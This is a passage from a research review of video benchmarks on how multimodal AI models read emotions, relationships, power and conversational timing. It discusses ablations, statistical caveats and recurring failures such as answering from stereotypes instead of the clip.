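LLaVA-NeXT-Video, MiniCPM-V2.6 and Qwen2-VL, which are also built on Qwen2-7B, gained more, scoring 4 to 7 points above the text-only baseline, so pictures can help a small model. Mathur and colleagues suggest that LongVA does worse because it treats a video as one long image, while Qwen2-VL represents how the scene changes over time. That is plausible, but the models also differ in their training data.

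### Without the words that name a relationship

Zhang and colleagues used their second set of transcripts, in which placeholders replace words such as "Dad" and "Your Honor", to check how much Qwen3-VL-32B relies on such words. They also tested the model with the pictures alone and with the words alone. The table shows the percentage of exact matches on the PIVOTS-Bench scales, and the "other five" columns again leave out power.

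| Input | Social-IQ clips: all six scales | Other five | YouTube videos: all six scales | Other five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures only | 33.7 | 27.7 | 31.2 | 21.1 |
| Words only | 31.4 | 26.4 | 37.8 | 33.3 |
| Words only, relationships masked | 29.0 | 23.8 | 33.6 | 29.6 |
| Pictures and words | 34.5 | 28.6 | 40.8 | 35.2 |
| Pictures and masked words | 35.8 | 30.4 | 32.2 | 28.7 |

On the Social-IQ clips, the model did about equally well with pictures alone or words alone, and having both hardly helped. On the YouTube videos, the model scored 21 percent with pictures alone on the five scales other than power, about what guessing would give. This fits Zhang and colleagues' view that the YouTube conversations are more restrained, so the relationship shows mostly in what people say.

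The power scores don't reflect this difference. Given only pictures, the model got 80 percent of the YouTube power ratings right, its best result on that scale in any of the five runs. It probably answered 0 more often when it had less information, and 0 is usually the correct rating.

Masking the relationship words lowered the words-only score by 2.5 points on the Social-IQ clips and 4.2 on the YouTube videos. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the model benefits from these words but doesn't depend on them alone. That conclusion is reasonable, but the result doesn't show that the model judges people by their behaviour. In the invented clip, "I can't approve that this time" shows who is in charge without using a title, so masking would leave it unchanged.

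When the model also had pictures, masking lowered the score by 8.6 points on the YouTube videos but raised it by 1.3 points on the Social-IQ clips. Zhang and colleagues suggest that without role words the model struggled to match the pictures to the right person in the YouTube conversations. The rise on Social-IQ is harder to explain because it comes mainly from valence, where accuracy went from 34 to 43 percent, and hiding the word "mother" shouldn't make it easier to tell whether a conversation is pleasant. Masking may just have changed which score the model tended to give. None of these runs beat the 50 percent the model would get by always giving the most common answer, so small differences between them are weak evidence of what it understood.

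### Without the sound

Zhang and colleagues measured what sound adds by testing Qwen3-Omni-30B, which accepts audio input, with and without sound. The model had the pictures and transcript in both runs, so removing the sound took away tone, pauses and laughter but left the words. Its score fell from 40.9 to 32.6 percent on the Social-IQ clips and from 40.1 to 38.3 percent on the YouTube videos.

On the YouTube videos, accuracy without sound fell only slightly on average, but it fell by 15.5 points on involvement and rose by 7.9 on valence and 6.2 on permanence. Each figure rests on roughly 100 answers, so the two rises could easily be chance, though the fall is less likely to be. Sound may therefore matter for judging how close two people are in restrained conversations, and a tester who saw only the average could miss this.

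*MoMentS* (Villa-Cueva, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) replaces the transcript with sound in 2,335 multiple-choice questions about what characters in 168 short films think, want and feel. While annotators wrote the wrong options, a GPT model tried each question without the film, and their software flagged sets of options if the model answered correctly at least five times out of six. The table shows the results when models received only the scene each question was about.

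| Model | Transcript | Sound | Pictures and transcript | Pictures and sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 45.8 | 48.5 | 56.2 | 55.6 |
| VideoLLaMA2-7B | 38.4 | 34.2 | 43.1 | 43.6 |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 47.1 | 39.6 | 50.2 | 48.3 |

A recording contains the words as well as the tone, so a model that understood speech perfectly should do at least as well with sound as with a transcript. The three models did about equally well with either when they also had pictures, but without pictures, two of them did clearly worse with sound. They may have misheard some words, which would cancel out anything they learned from the tone. Replacing the transcript with sound can't separate these effects, so adding sound to a transcript, as Zhang and colleagues did, is the better way to measure the value of tone.

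### Clips with no speech

Mime performers tell the whole story through movement, so their videos are meant to be understood without sound, unlike a silenced conversation. *MIMEQA*, a 2025 benchmark by Li, Tjandrasuwita and colleagues, contains 806 questions about 101 mime videos from YouTube. Models answer in their own words, and a model judge compares each answer with the key. The judge agreed with a human grader on 92 percent of 352 answers.

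| Who answered | Question only | Question and video |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 13.2 | 20.1 |
| LLaVA-Video | 17.2 | 19.4 |
| InternVL2.5 | 20.6 | 21.6 |
| VideoLLaMA3 | 19.5 | 22.2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 13.3 | 30.6 |
| GPT-4o | 18.1 | 31.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 15.5 | 38.3 |
| People | – | 86.0 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 23 points from the video, and the four open models gained between 1 and 7. This supports Mathur and colleagues' view that the Gemini models get more from pictures than the small open models do. However, 38 percent is still far below what people score when nobody speaks.

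Even without answer options, a model can sometimes guess the answer from the question alone. InternVL2.5 got 44 percent of the questions about social judgement right without the video and 33 percent with it. In one video, surgeons use their phones during an operation and leave one inside the patient, who dies. Asked how the surgeons' actions fit with their professionalism, Gemini 1.5 Pro answered that they behaved professionally, which is a sensible guess about surgeons in general but wrong for this video.

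Written words in the videos seem to help too. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 45 percent on videos with meaningful text, such as a sign or banner, and 32 percent on the rest. The videos with text may have been easier in other ways, but adding only the title raised Qwen2.5-VL's score from 20 to 24 percent.

A low score on MimeQA partly reflects difficulty recognising mimed objects, such as a heavy stone or a violin, as well as difficulty understanding people. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 28 percent of the questions about these objects right, while people got 90 percent. On questions about emotion, it got 44 percent and people got 84. Li and colleagues argue that skill with mime carries over to ordinary clips, because training a small Qwen model on MimeQA improved its score on Social-IQ 2.0. But the average gain was 1.2 points, with a standard deviation of 3.0 across five splits of the data, so there may have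 been no real improvement.

The models in the table date from 2024 and 2025, so their scores are poor evidence about current systems. A newer test, *Before Words, Beyond Speech* (2026), covers nonverbal social reasoning in early childhood, including questions about what someone is paying attention to, how people react and why. People scored 87.5 percent, while four small open models (4 to 7 billion parameters) scored between 42 and 63 percent on its multiple-choice questions. The gap may be narrower for the largest models.

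### Why a small drop proves little

A model that uses both words and pictures can score almost as well with only one of them, because the two often contain the same information. A score that barely changes without the pictures therefore doesn't show that the model ignores them.

Suppose a test has 100 four-option questions. A perfectly attentive model could answer 60 of them from either the words or the pictures alone, 10 from only the words, and 3 from only the pictures. It guesses on the other 27.

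| Input | Answers it can work out | Expected correct guesses | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words and pictures | 73 | 6.75 | 80 |
| Words only | 70 | 7.5 | 78 |
| Pictures only | 63 | 9.25 | 72 |

Removing the pictures lowers this model's score by only 2 points, although the pictures-only run shows that it can work out 63 answers from them. A model that ignored the pictures would score about 25 percent on that run, assuming it couldn't guess from the wording of the options.

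A small change in score can also come from large changes that cancel out. If LongVA's pictures corrected 60 of its language model's answers and made 53 others wrong, the net gain would be 7 questions, about what Mathur and colleagues found. The pictures would change many answers, but about half of the changes would be for the worse. Reporting how many answers changed in each direction would show this.

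The net gain is also uncertain. If exactly one of LongVA and its language model was right on 190 of the 943 questions, the margin of error on the gap between them would be about 2.9 points. The true gain from the pictures could then be anywhere from slightly below zero to nearly 4 points.

A model can miss a visual cue because the sampled frames don't include it. In *MoMentS*, each model received 64 frames, either from the relevant scene or from the whole film up to that point. Scenes average 42 seconds, so the model gets about three frames every two seconds. The longer stretches average 388 seconds, or one frame every six seconds, so only about seven frames show the scene itself. Five of the six models that take pictures and text gained more from the pictures when they had only the scene. LLaVA-Video-72B, the best of them, gained 5.6 points with the scene and 2.8 with the longer stretch.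 Someone who tested only the longer stretch might blame the model for missing a look that wasn't in its input.

The prompt can also affect how much a model gets from the pictures. *Cognitive Chain-of-Thought (CoCoT)* (2025) describes a structured prompt that leads a model from what people visibly do to what they might be thinking. On *MoMentS*, the prompt raised Gemini 3.0 Flash's score by 6.5 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro's by 5, but lowered GPT-5.2's by 0.4. Some of the gains may come from more careful reasoning about the dialogue. Still, an ablation with a single prompt may underestimate how much the model can use the pictures.

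A large drop isn't conclusive either. A model that always had pictures in training may perform badly without them because the input is unfamiliar, much as T5-small did worse when it received every input at once. Using pictures from an unrelated clip instead keeps the input in its usual form, but they may mislead the model, so it is best to report results both without pictures and with unrelated ones.

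### Clips whose cues disagree

If two inputs contain the same information, removing one can't show which of them the model followed, but a clip in which they conflict can. Han, Zhu and colleagues (2025) built such a test from film and television clips for *Benchmarking and Bridging Emotion Conflicts for Multimodal Emotion Reasoning*. In one clip, a man whose wife has lost her memory and no longer knows him speaks calmly while his face shows grief.

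For each clip, GPT-4o labelled the emotion in the pictures and the emotion in the sound separately. Emotion-LLaMA, a model specialised in emotion, labelled the clip as a whole. Three annotators checked the labels. The researchers then made three groups of 500 clips. The overall emotion matches only the pictures in one group, only the sound in another, and both in the last. The table shows accuracy for each group.

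| Model | Input besides text | Only the picture matches | Only the sound matches | Everything agrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SALMONN | Sound | 29.4 | 53.4 | 47.7 |
| Chat-UniVi | Pictures | 43.4 | 42.3 | 50.4 |
| VITA-1.5 | Both | 49.4 | 57.5 | 57.2 |
| Emotion-LLaMA | Both | 47.7 | 59.9 | 59.2 |

The two models with both inputs scored 8 and 12 points lower when the face showed the true emotion than when the voice did. Emotion-LLaMA was as accurate when the picture was misleading as when everything agreed, as one would expect if it relies mostly on the sound. This wouldn't have been visible in its overall score.

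The model's preference for sound comes partly from how it receives its input. Emotion-LLaMA turns the pictures into 256 tokens and the sound into one. Han and colleagues trained versions that repeated the sound token up to 256 times, which added no information. When there were as many sound tokens as picture tokens, the preference reversed, and the model did better on the clips where the face was right. They think the model favours sound because it arrives in a compact form, while the picture tokens are sparse and noisy.

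Emotion-LLaMA helped write the answer key, which is a weakness. If the model already favoured voices and the annotators left some of its wrong labels uncorrected, clips whose real emotion was in the face would have ended up in the sound group, exaggerating the gap. VITA-1.5 had no part in the labelling and shows a smaller gap in the same direction, which makes the finding more credible, although it was scored against the same key.

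### Exposing a model that reads only the words

Suppose a model has learned that people are usually disappointed when a manager refuses them a day off, and that they often hide it. Asked how the employee in the invented clip feels, it ignores the pictures and still chooses the correct answer, B, "Disappointed, but unwilling to show it". The table compares this model with one that uses both the words and the employee's lowered eyes.

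| Run | Model that reads only the words | Model that uses both |
|---|---|---|
| Options alone | Guesses | Guesses |
| Question and transcript | B | B |
| All inputs | B | B |
| Pictures without transcript | Guesses | B, or guesses |
| Same words, but the employee beams with relief | B (wrong) | A (correct) |

Removing the pictures doesn't distinguish the two models, because both can answer from the words alone. Removing the transcript might distinguish them, but without the words, someone who looks down could be sad, shy or checking the time, so the second model may fail too. Masking titles has no effect because the clip has none.

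In the last run, the tester films the same lines with the same actors, but this time the employee smiles with relief after the refusal, perhaps because it provides an excuse to skip a family party. The correct answer becomes A, "Relieved". The transcript is identical, so a model that reads only the words has to give the same answer to both clips and can get at most one right.

Scoring clips in pairs shows whether a model uses the video. If credit requires getting both versions right, a model that reads only the words scores zero, and one that guesses among four options scores about 6 percent. VIBE does something similar with expressions that can have two meanings. Pairs with the same face and different words are also necessary, or a model that reads only faces would look better than it is. In one of these, the manager could say "Take Friday off, you've earned it" while the employee looks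 down in the same way, perhaps out of embarrassment at the praise.

People should watch both versions before any model is tested on them. If viewers don't change their answer when the employee's face changes, the problem is with the footage, and a model shouldn't be marked down for giving the same answer to both.

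## Where models fail

A model's answer to a social question can be marked wrong because of a perception error, where the model misses a cue or reports one that isn't in the clip, or an inference error, where it notices the cue but draws the wrong conclusion. The answer may also be reasonable and the answer key wrong or too narrow. Testers need to know which problem they have, because sampling more frames won't help a model that sees a smile but misunderstands it, and changing the model won't fix a bad answer key.

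### A smile taken for joy

Chakraborty and colleagues built VIBE after a puzzling result on a simpler task, naming a speaker's emotion. They tested models on more than 9,000 short clips from Chinese and English television shows. GPT-4o mini, given only the transcript, reached a weighted F1 of 0.54. None of the four vision-language models matched it, whether given pictures, transcript or both. Their best score, 0.49, came from InternVL2-26B with the transcript alone, and adding the pictures lowered it to 0.47.

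GPT-4o mini is a stronger language model than the other four, so the gap doesn't show that the pictures were useless. The researchers combined votes from runs that used the transcript, descriptions of the pictures, or both. This raised F1 on the Chinese clips to 0.59, from 0.57 with the transcript alone.

Chakraborty and colleagues had InternVL2-26B describe clips for which it or GPT-4o mini had named the wrong emotion. GPT-4o split each description into cues, such as a smile, and interpretations of them, such as happiness, and people checked both. About 27 percent of the 1,200 cues weren't in the clip. Another 20 percent were in the clip but misinterpreted, which is 27.5 percent of the real cues. InternVL2 therefore invented cues somewhat more often than it misinterpreted real ones. Chakraborty and colleagues call misinterpretation the most common failure, but they base this on a later analysis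 that extended the human checks to unchecked cues with similar wording.

The benchmark tests only whether models misread cues, because it keeps only cues that people confirmed. In the scene of the man smiling with tears in his eyes, InternVL2 detected the smile and interpreted it as joy. Each question offers two readings, one from the original machine-written description and an alternative by GPT-4o mini. The question counts in this table are inferred from the published percentages.

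| Type of question | Questions | GPT-4o mini | InternVL2-8B | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original reading is right | 745 | 92.3 | 95.4 | about 95 |
| Original reading is wrong, and the right option replaces it | 122 | 31.1 | 13.1 | 88.9 |
| Original reading is wrong, and the right option denies it | 127 | 17.3 | 5.5 | 81.8 |
| All | 994 | 75.3 | 73.8 | 92.5 |

GPT-4o mini scored highest overall, with 748 correct answers. Always choosing the original reading would give 745. On the 249 questions where that reading was wrong, GPT-4o mini got 24 percent right, far below the 50 percent expected from guessing.

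One explanation is that the models attach a standard meaning to each cue, so that a smile means joy whatever else is in the picture. Another is that the answer options are flawed, and the models prefer the wording of the original descriptions or avoid options that merely deny something. Running the questions without the clips would help distinguish these explanations. The answer key is less likely to be at fault, since at least two annotators had to agree on each reading and new viewers mostly chose the same one.

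The six models date from 2024 and early 2025, and the questions grew out of one model's mistakes. Newer models may not share them.

### Emotions in conversation

*EmoBench-M* (Hu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested 27 models on 13 tasks. Gemini 3.0 Pro and GPT-5.2, both from late 2025, came first and second.

| Level | Random guessing | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3.0 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising basic emotions | 23.1 | 65.0 | 69.3 |
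| Emotions in conversation | 19.8 | 57.5 | 62.3 |
| Humour, sarcasm and reasons for laughter | 33.3 | 77.0 | 80.0 |
| Average | 25.4 | 66.5 | 70.5 |

Both models did worst on conversation, mostly because of one of the five conversation tasks, so their low scores may not mean that they have trouble using context. That task asks for both a speaker's emotion, from seven options, and intention, from eight. Random guessing would get both right less than 2 percent of the time, and no model scored above 16 percent. Gemini 3.0 Flash averaged 56 percent on all five conversation tasks but 67 percent on the other four, above its 62 percent for basic emotions. Without the joint task, both leaders would also score higher on conversation than on basic emotions.

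Many of Gemini 3.0 Pro's remaining mistakes were confusions between similar emotions, such as fear and sadness. In one task, an actor speaks a sentence and the model picks one of eight emotions, which include both "calm" and "neutral". A model that confuses those two has arguably not misread the person. Hu and colleagues kept a clip only if at least two of three reviewers chose its original label. This removes the most doubtful clips, but "calm" and "neutral" still overlap in meaning.

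Gemini 3.0 Pro scored 72 percent on this task and GPT-5.2 scored 59. GPT-5.2 received no sound, so some of its errors come from missing audio. This might also explain its lower score on sarcasm, which often depends on tone. GPT-5.2 got 73 percent on sarcasm and 82 on humour, while Gemini 3.0 Pro got 86 and 83. (The paper's text describes sarcasm as harder than humour for Gemini, but its reported scores are the other way round.) Sound alone isn't enough, though, because the older Gemini 2.0 Flash also received it and got only 65 percent on sarcasm.

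### Emotions that change

A single label can't describe someone who starts a conversation hopeful and ends it disappointed. *EmoTrans* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, April 2026) tested 18 models on 1,000 clips, most of them 2 to 6 seconds long. For each person in a clip, the model must decide whether the emotion changes, name the emotions before and after, and explain the change. For the employee in the invented clip, the answer might be "neutral, then sadness".

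GPT-5.4 had the highest average score, 49.3 percent. It did best at detecting changes, with 75.4 percent, but 724 of the clips contain a change, so a model that always answered yes could score up to about 72 percent. It scored 40.5 percent on naming the emotions. It got at least one of the two emotions right 83 percent of the time, but both only 47 percent of the time.

GPT-5.4's score for naming emotions fell from 48.3 percent in clips with one person to 21.6 percent in clips with more. Hu and colleagues conclude that models have trouble matching emotions to the right individuals. However, each question covers everyone in the clip. If a model has to be right about all of them, one that judged each person with 48.3 percent accuracy would get both people right in only 23 percent of two-person clips. Most of the fall could therefore come from having to judge more people per question. On detection,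 the same calculation predicts 65 percent for two people, but GPT-5.4 scored 56, so some real difficulty probably remains.

In the last task, the clip stops just before the emotion changes, and the model predicts the next one. The best score was 36 percent, from ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-2.0-lite. The task may be hard for people too. Someone who watched the invented clip only up to the request for Friday off would have to guess the manager's reply and then how the employee felt about it. Without a human score, it is unclear how much of the shortfall is due to the models and how much to the difficulty of the task.

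Giving models more time to reason hardly helped. The thinking versions of three models gained between 0.04 and 2 points on average. In *EmoBench-M*, the thinking versions of Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen3-VL-8B did worse than the ordinary ones, with Qwen3-VL-8B losing 6 points. Both papers attribute this to weaknesses in perception, which more reasoning can't fix. That explanation fits the results, but the papers share a lead author and a source of footage, so they aren't fully independent evidence.

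### Relationships and who is in charge

In PIVOTS-Bench, Zhang and colleagues scored models on their ratings of six qualities of a relationship. The table shows what percentage of ratings by models released in 2025 were exactly correct.

| Scale | GPT-5: Social-IQ clips | GPT-5: YouTube | Gemini 2.5 Pro: Social-IQ clips | Gemini 2.5 Pro: YouTube | Qwen3-VL-32B: Social-IQ clips | Qwen3-VL-32B: YouTube |
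|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power | 65.1 | 73.7 | 61.3 | 69.5 | 62.6 | 67.9 |
| Involvement | 60.3 | 50.4 | 50.8 | 55.1 | 23.8 | 32.4 |
| Valence | 55.7 | 48.3 | 33.8 | 31.8 | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Objective | 42.3 | 61.1 | 51.6 | 61.0 | 23.8 | 29.5 |
| Permanence | 56.6 | 60.7 | 47.0 | 54.2 | 30.3 | 35.9 |
| Stance | 61.4 | 58.9 | 41.9 | 56.4 | 31.5 | 43.1 |
| Average | 56.9 | 58.9 | 47.7 | 54.7 | 34.5 | 40.8 |

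In Zhang and colleagues' tests, valence was Gemini's weakest scale on both groups of clips and GPT-5's weakest on the YouTube videos. They write that objective was also harder than the other scales for all models, but it was Gemini's second-best scale on both groups. For GPT-5, objective was second-best on the YouTube videos and weakest on the other group.

The high scores for power are misleading. Across both groups of clips, GPT-5 got 67 percent on power, but always answering that the people are equals would get 71 percent. On valence, it got 54 percent, and always answering +1 would get 55. Its clearest gain over always giving the most common answer was on involvement, where it got 58 percent against 45. All of GPT-5's scores may be too high, because it drafted the answer key.

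Gemini's combined score on valence was 33 percent, 22 points below the score for always answering +1. Zhang and colleagues suggest that models miss tone of voice. But some of these errors may be near misses, such as choosing 0 or +2 for a pleasant conversation that the raters marked +1. Those would be disagreements about the boundary between levels, which are less serious than mistaking warmth for hostility.

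In a separate task, models picked the two visual cues that best support a rating. GPT-5 scored 60 percent and Gemini 48 percent, while guessing would score 40 percent. Gemini's ratings may therefore depend little on the right visual evidence, though this task used only the Social-IQ clips.

SIV-Bench shows that seeing a scene is a different problem from understanding it. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of the 12 models in Kong and colleagues' main results, correctly answered 85 percent of the questions about what is visible. It scored 60 percent on questions about what would happen next or under other conditions, and 54 percent on questions about feelings, intentions, attitudes and relationships.

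The questions about relationships were usually the hardest, partly because they have 14 options instead of 5, so random guessing scores 7 percent instead of 20. But models also often labeled a boss and employee as colleagues, or a coach and player as teammates. These answers reflect the shared workplace or sport but miss the difference in authority. On the invented clip, a model making this mistake would fail to identify the manager as the one who decides.

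Some errors come from inference. Models labelled people in a classroom as teacher and student without taking their behaviour into account. In one clip, models called two friends teammates even though they wore the shirts of different sports teams, which usually indicates rival teams. Other errors come from perception, such as missing a person's apparent age, which can distinguish a parent and child from siblings.

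Kong and colleagues also gave the 200 questions that models most often got wrong to three new people. The people scored 74.4 percent, Gemini 3 Pro scored 45.5 and GPT-5.1 scored 39.0. The gap is probably exaggerated, because the researchers selected the questions only by how often models missed them. The new participants disagreed with the answer key on about a quarter of the questions, even though the original annotators had been unanimous, so some of the models' "errors" may be reasonable readings.

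Kong and colleagues count it as a failure that GPT-5.1 often declined to draw social or cultural conclusions from people's appearance. Humans drew such conclusions readily and matched the answer key more often. But a company might want this caution in a product that talks about strangers. Text-only models made the opposite mistake when they took film characters for Muslims because the characters said *Inshallah*.

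### Causes and alternatives

A clip of real life shows what happened but not what would have happened if someone had acted differently. *SocialReasonBench* (Huang, Shi and colleagues, August 2026) avoids this problem by using a video game, *Detroit: Become Human*, in which players' choices lead to different scenes. It has 532 questions with six options each. For questions about an alternative choice, the correct answer is what the game shows when a player makes that choice.

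In one game scene, Agent Beta demands that Agent Alpha send away a police helicopter, and Alpha can comply or refuse. After watching Alpha comply, the model has to answer, "If Agent Alpha refuses the request, what would be the most direct consequence?" In the game, refusing makes Beta more agitated. GPT-4o instead drew on real police operations and chose an option about wind from the rotor blades.

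The table groups the results by the kind of question and gives the percentage of correct answers, calculated from the published scores.

| Who answered | Input | Intentions, next actions and emotions (272 questions) | Causes and alternatives (145 questions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Video | 90.8 | 86.9 |
| GPT-4o | 32 pictures, no sound | 78.3 | 53.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32 pictures, no sound | 75.4 | 57.9 |
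| Gemini 3 Pro | Video with sound | 72.8 | 67.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Video with sound | 69.1 | 57.9 |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B | Video with sound | 64.0 | 37.2 |

Six of the eight models did significantly worse on causes and alternatives. Huang and colleagues stress this comparison because each model gets the same input for both kinds of question, but that input may suit one kind better than the other. When they removed the sound for Gemini 3 Pro, its scores fell most on causes and emotions. GPT-4o had no access to the spoken dialogue, so its low score on causes may partly reflect missing evidence. Missing sound can't explain the whole pattern, since Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-Omni had sound and still dropped by 11 and 27 points.

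Gemini 3 Pro's score dropped by only 5 points, which isn't significant. It may be better at this kind of reasoning than the older GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both from 2024. It may also have had an advantage, because Gemini models chose the clips and wrote the questions. Huang and colleagues replaced the names in the questions with ones like "Agent Alpha" so that models couldn't rely on online guides to the game. But the footage is still recognisable, so a model that knew the plot could answer without the reasoning.

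The remaining questions include 21 about moral dilemmas, on which GPT-4o got 6 right and Gemini 3 Pro got 14. The 95 percent intervals overlap, at about 14 to 50 percent and 45 to 83 percent. A bigger problem is that the scoring treats the option most players chose as correct. Players may choose an option because they are curious about the next scene or want a particular ending, and a popular choice isn't necessarily right. Huang and colleagues draw no conclusion about moral reasoning from these questions.

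On SIV-Bench, by contrast, most models did better on questions about what would happen if something were different than on questions about what would happen next. One question asks how a caretaker's approach might change if a patient responded better to spoken instructions, and common sense is enough to reach the likely answer, less physical intervention. In the game, the answer is whatever the scriptwriters decided, although people got 88 percent of those questions right. Models can therefore answer some questions about alternatives, but they do badly when the answer depends more on the clip than on general knowledge.

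### Who is speaking to whom

Du and colleagues published MSIU-Bench in November 2026. They tested 21 models, including Gemini 4 Argon, on conversations filmed with wearable cameras and on recorded games in which players lie about their roles. In one question, a player says "I think he is the robber," and the model has to work out which player "he" is.

Argon scored 66 percent on the main set of tasks, and the best open model, video-SALMONN 2 Pro 32B, scored 46 percent. Argon correctly answered 81 percent of the questions about pronouns like this one, but averaged 47 percent on questions about how a conversation changes. The table shows how often it recognised four kinds of change.

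| Change during the clip | Recognised by Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|
| The wearer speaks, then someone speaks to the wearer | 58.8% |
| Someone speaks to the wearer, then the wearer speaks | 64.7% |
| Someone speaks to another person, then to the wearer | 25.0% |
| Someone speaks to the wearer, then to another person | 13.7% |

In the first two rows, the voice changes between the wearer's and someone else's. In the last two, the wearer is silent at both points, and only gaze, posture or the words show that the speaker has turned to someone else. Argon also wrongly included the wearer in the conversation in 101 of the 150 cases where they took no part.

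Every model had trouble even noticing a change. Du and colleagues measured this with balanced accuracy, the average of the scores on clips with a change and clips without one. Guessing gives 50 percent, and the 21 models scored between 48 and 54.

Overall accuracy can hide failures like these. On a task about who is speaking at the end of a clip, the open model video-SALMONN 2 Pro 32B scored 79 percent and Argon scored 72 percent. But in the 18 clips where the wearer was speaking, video-SALMONN recognised this once and Argon 16 times. An assistant in smart glasses would be of little use if it couldn't tell when its owner was talking.

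Further training is one way to separate perception from inference. Du and colleagues trained four open models on 28,332 questions of the same kinds, using separate clips. Gemma-4-12B's score on questions about change rose from 33 to 71 percent, well above Argon's. This large gain suggests that many of the original errors came from unfamiliarity with the benchmark's category definitions, such as when a conversation counts as "background". The models may also have learned which answers are common.

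Training helped much less with matching a voice to a person. The 8-billion-parameter model D-ORCA improved by about 6 points on the two tasks that test this, and remained more than 30 points behind Argon. The problem here is probably perception. If a model can't tell who is talking, it can't reliably work out who feels hurt or who has the authority to refuse.

### When to respond

An assistant that understands a person well may still speak at the wrong moment. PsycheMME tests whether models can judge when to speak, along with seven other skills. Hu and colleagues, a different team from the one that made the two emotion benchmarks, built PsycheMME and tested 17 models in October 2026, including Gemini 3.6 Flash, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

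Timing was the weakest skill for all 17 models. Models have to give reasons for their answers, and a judge rates how well the reasons fit the cues in the clip and whether they are logical. A correct answer earns 69 percent of the credit with adequate reasons and full credit only with strong ones. Under this scoring, Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 80 overall but 48 on timing, Claude Opus 5 scored 77 and 41, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 76 and 33.

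A timing question might be whether an assistant in the manager's office should speak straight after the employee says "That's fine", wait until the two have finished talking, or stay silent. The answer depends on what the employee feels, when the exchange is over and whether help would be welcome. In one published example, GPT-5.6 Sol chose a later moment to step in than the one in the answer key. In another, Gemini 3.6 Flash chose the right response but justified it with cues from the wrong part of the video.

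Models often gave poor reasons even for correct answers about timing. The judge, Qwen3.8-27B, found weak or contradicted support in 283 of 569 such answers (50 percent), compared with 8 percent of the other correct answers to questions with one right option. Some of the correct answers about timing may have been lucky guesses. The judge is also the highest-scoring open model in the test, but its own grasp of timing is doubtful, since it scored 29 on those questions.

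Some of the errors may also come from the answer key. On 21 timing questions, at least five of the eight proprietary models chose the same wrong option. The models may share a bias, such as offering help too early, or the option may be defensible. Five researchers approved every question, but checking a proposed answer is easier than choosing one without help. Having people answer the questions without seeing the key could settle this. Views on when to interrupt also differ between families, workplaces and cultures, so there may be no single correct moment.

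The models differed less on recognising what someone needs, but their ranking depended on the question format. Gemini 3.6 Flash and Claude Opus 5 scored nearly the same overall, at 70 and 69. Gemini did better on multiple-choice questions, but on the 35 questions that required a written answer, Claude gave a complete answer 69 percent of the time and Gemini 29 percent. Gemini's written answers usually identified only part of what the person needed.

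### Failures that recur

The most widespread failure is answering from what usually happens instead of from the clip. Models took a smile to mean joy in VIBE, a classroom to mean a lesson in SIV-Bench, and a police helicopter to be real in SocialReasonBench. In MimeQA, Gemini 1.5 Pro assumed that negligent surgeons were behaving professionally. Four teams found this failure with different footage and questions, so it is unlikely to be a quirk of one test. But VIBE, SIV-Bench and SocialReasonBench deliberately include hard questions or tempting wrong options, so their results don't show how often the failure would occur in ordinary use.

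Models struggled to detect change in two unrelated benchmarks. GPT-5.4 did barely better than always answering yes in *EmoTrans*, and the models in MSIU-Bench scored close to chance. Frame sampling may contribute, because a turn of the head can fall between two sampled frames.

Models also have trouble with differences in authority. They mistook bosses for colleagues in SIV-Bench, and they were far behind human raters at judging power in the French and Egyptian films. PIVOTS-Bench provides little evidence on this because most of its pairs are equals. People also disagree about power, so it is hard to tell the models' errors from problems with the answer key.

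Other findings rest mainly on one benchmark each. Of these eight benchmarks, only PsycheMME tests whether models know when to respond, and the evidence that models are worse at causes and alternatives comes mainly from SocialReasonBench. The best evidence that models struggle to match voices to people comes from MSIU-Bench, though Molmo2 also mixed up speakers in the film scenes.

The results also depend on the age of the models tested. VIBE's results stop at early 2025, and the main SIV-Bench results use models from 2025 or earlier. MSIU-Bench is the only one of the eight benchmarks with a Gemini 4 model, and none covers the models released after Argon in autumn 2026. Gemini 3 Pro's small drop on causes suggests that some weaknesses of older models may already be shrinking, but Argon's score of 14 percent on shifts of attention away from the wearer suggests that others remained in a much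 newer model.
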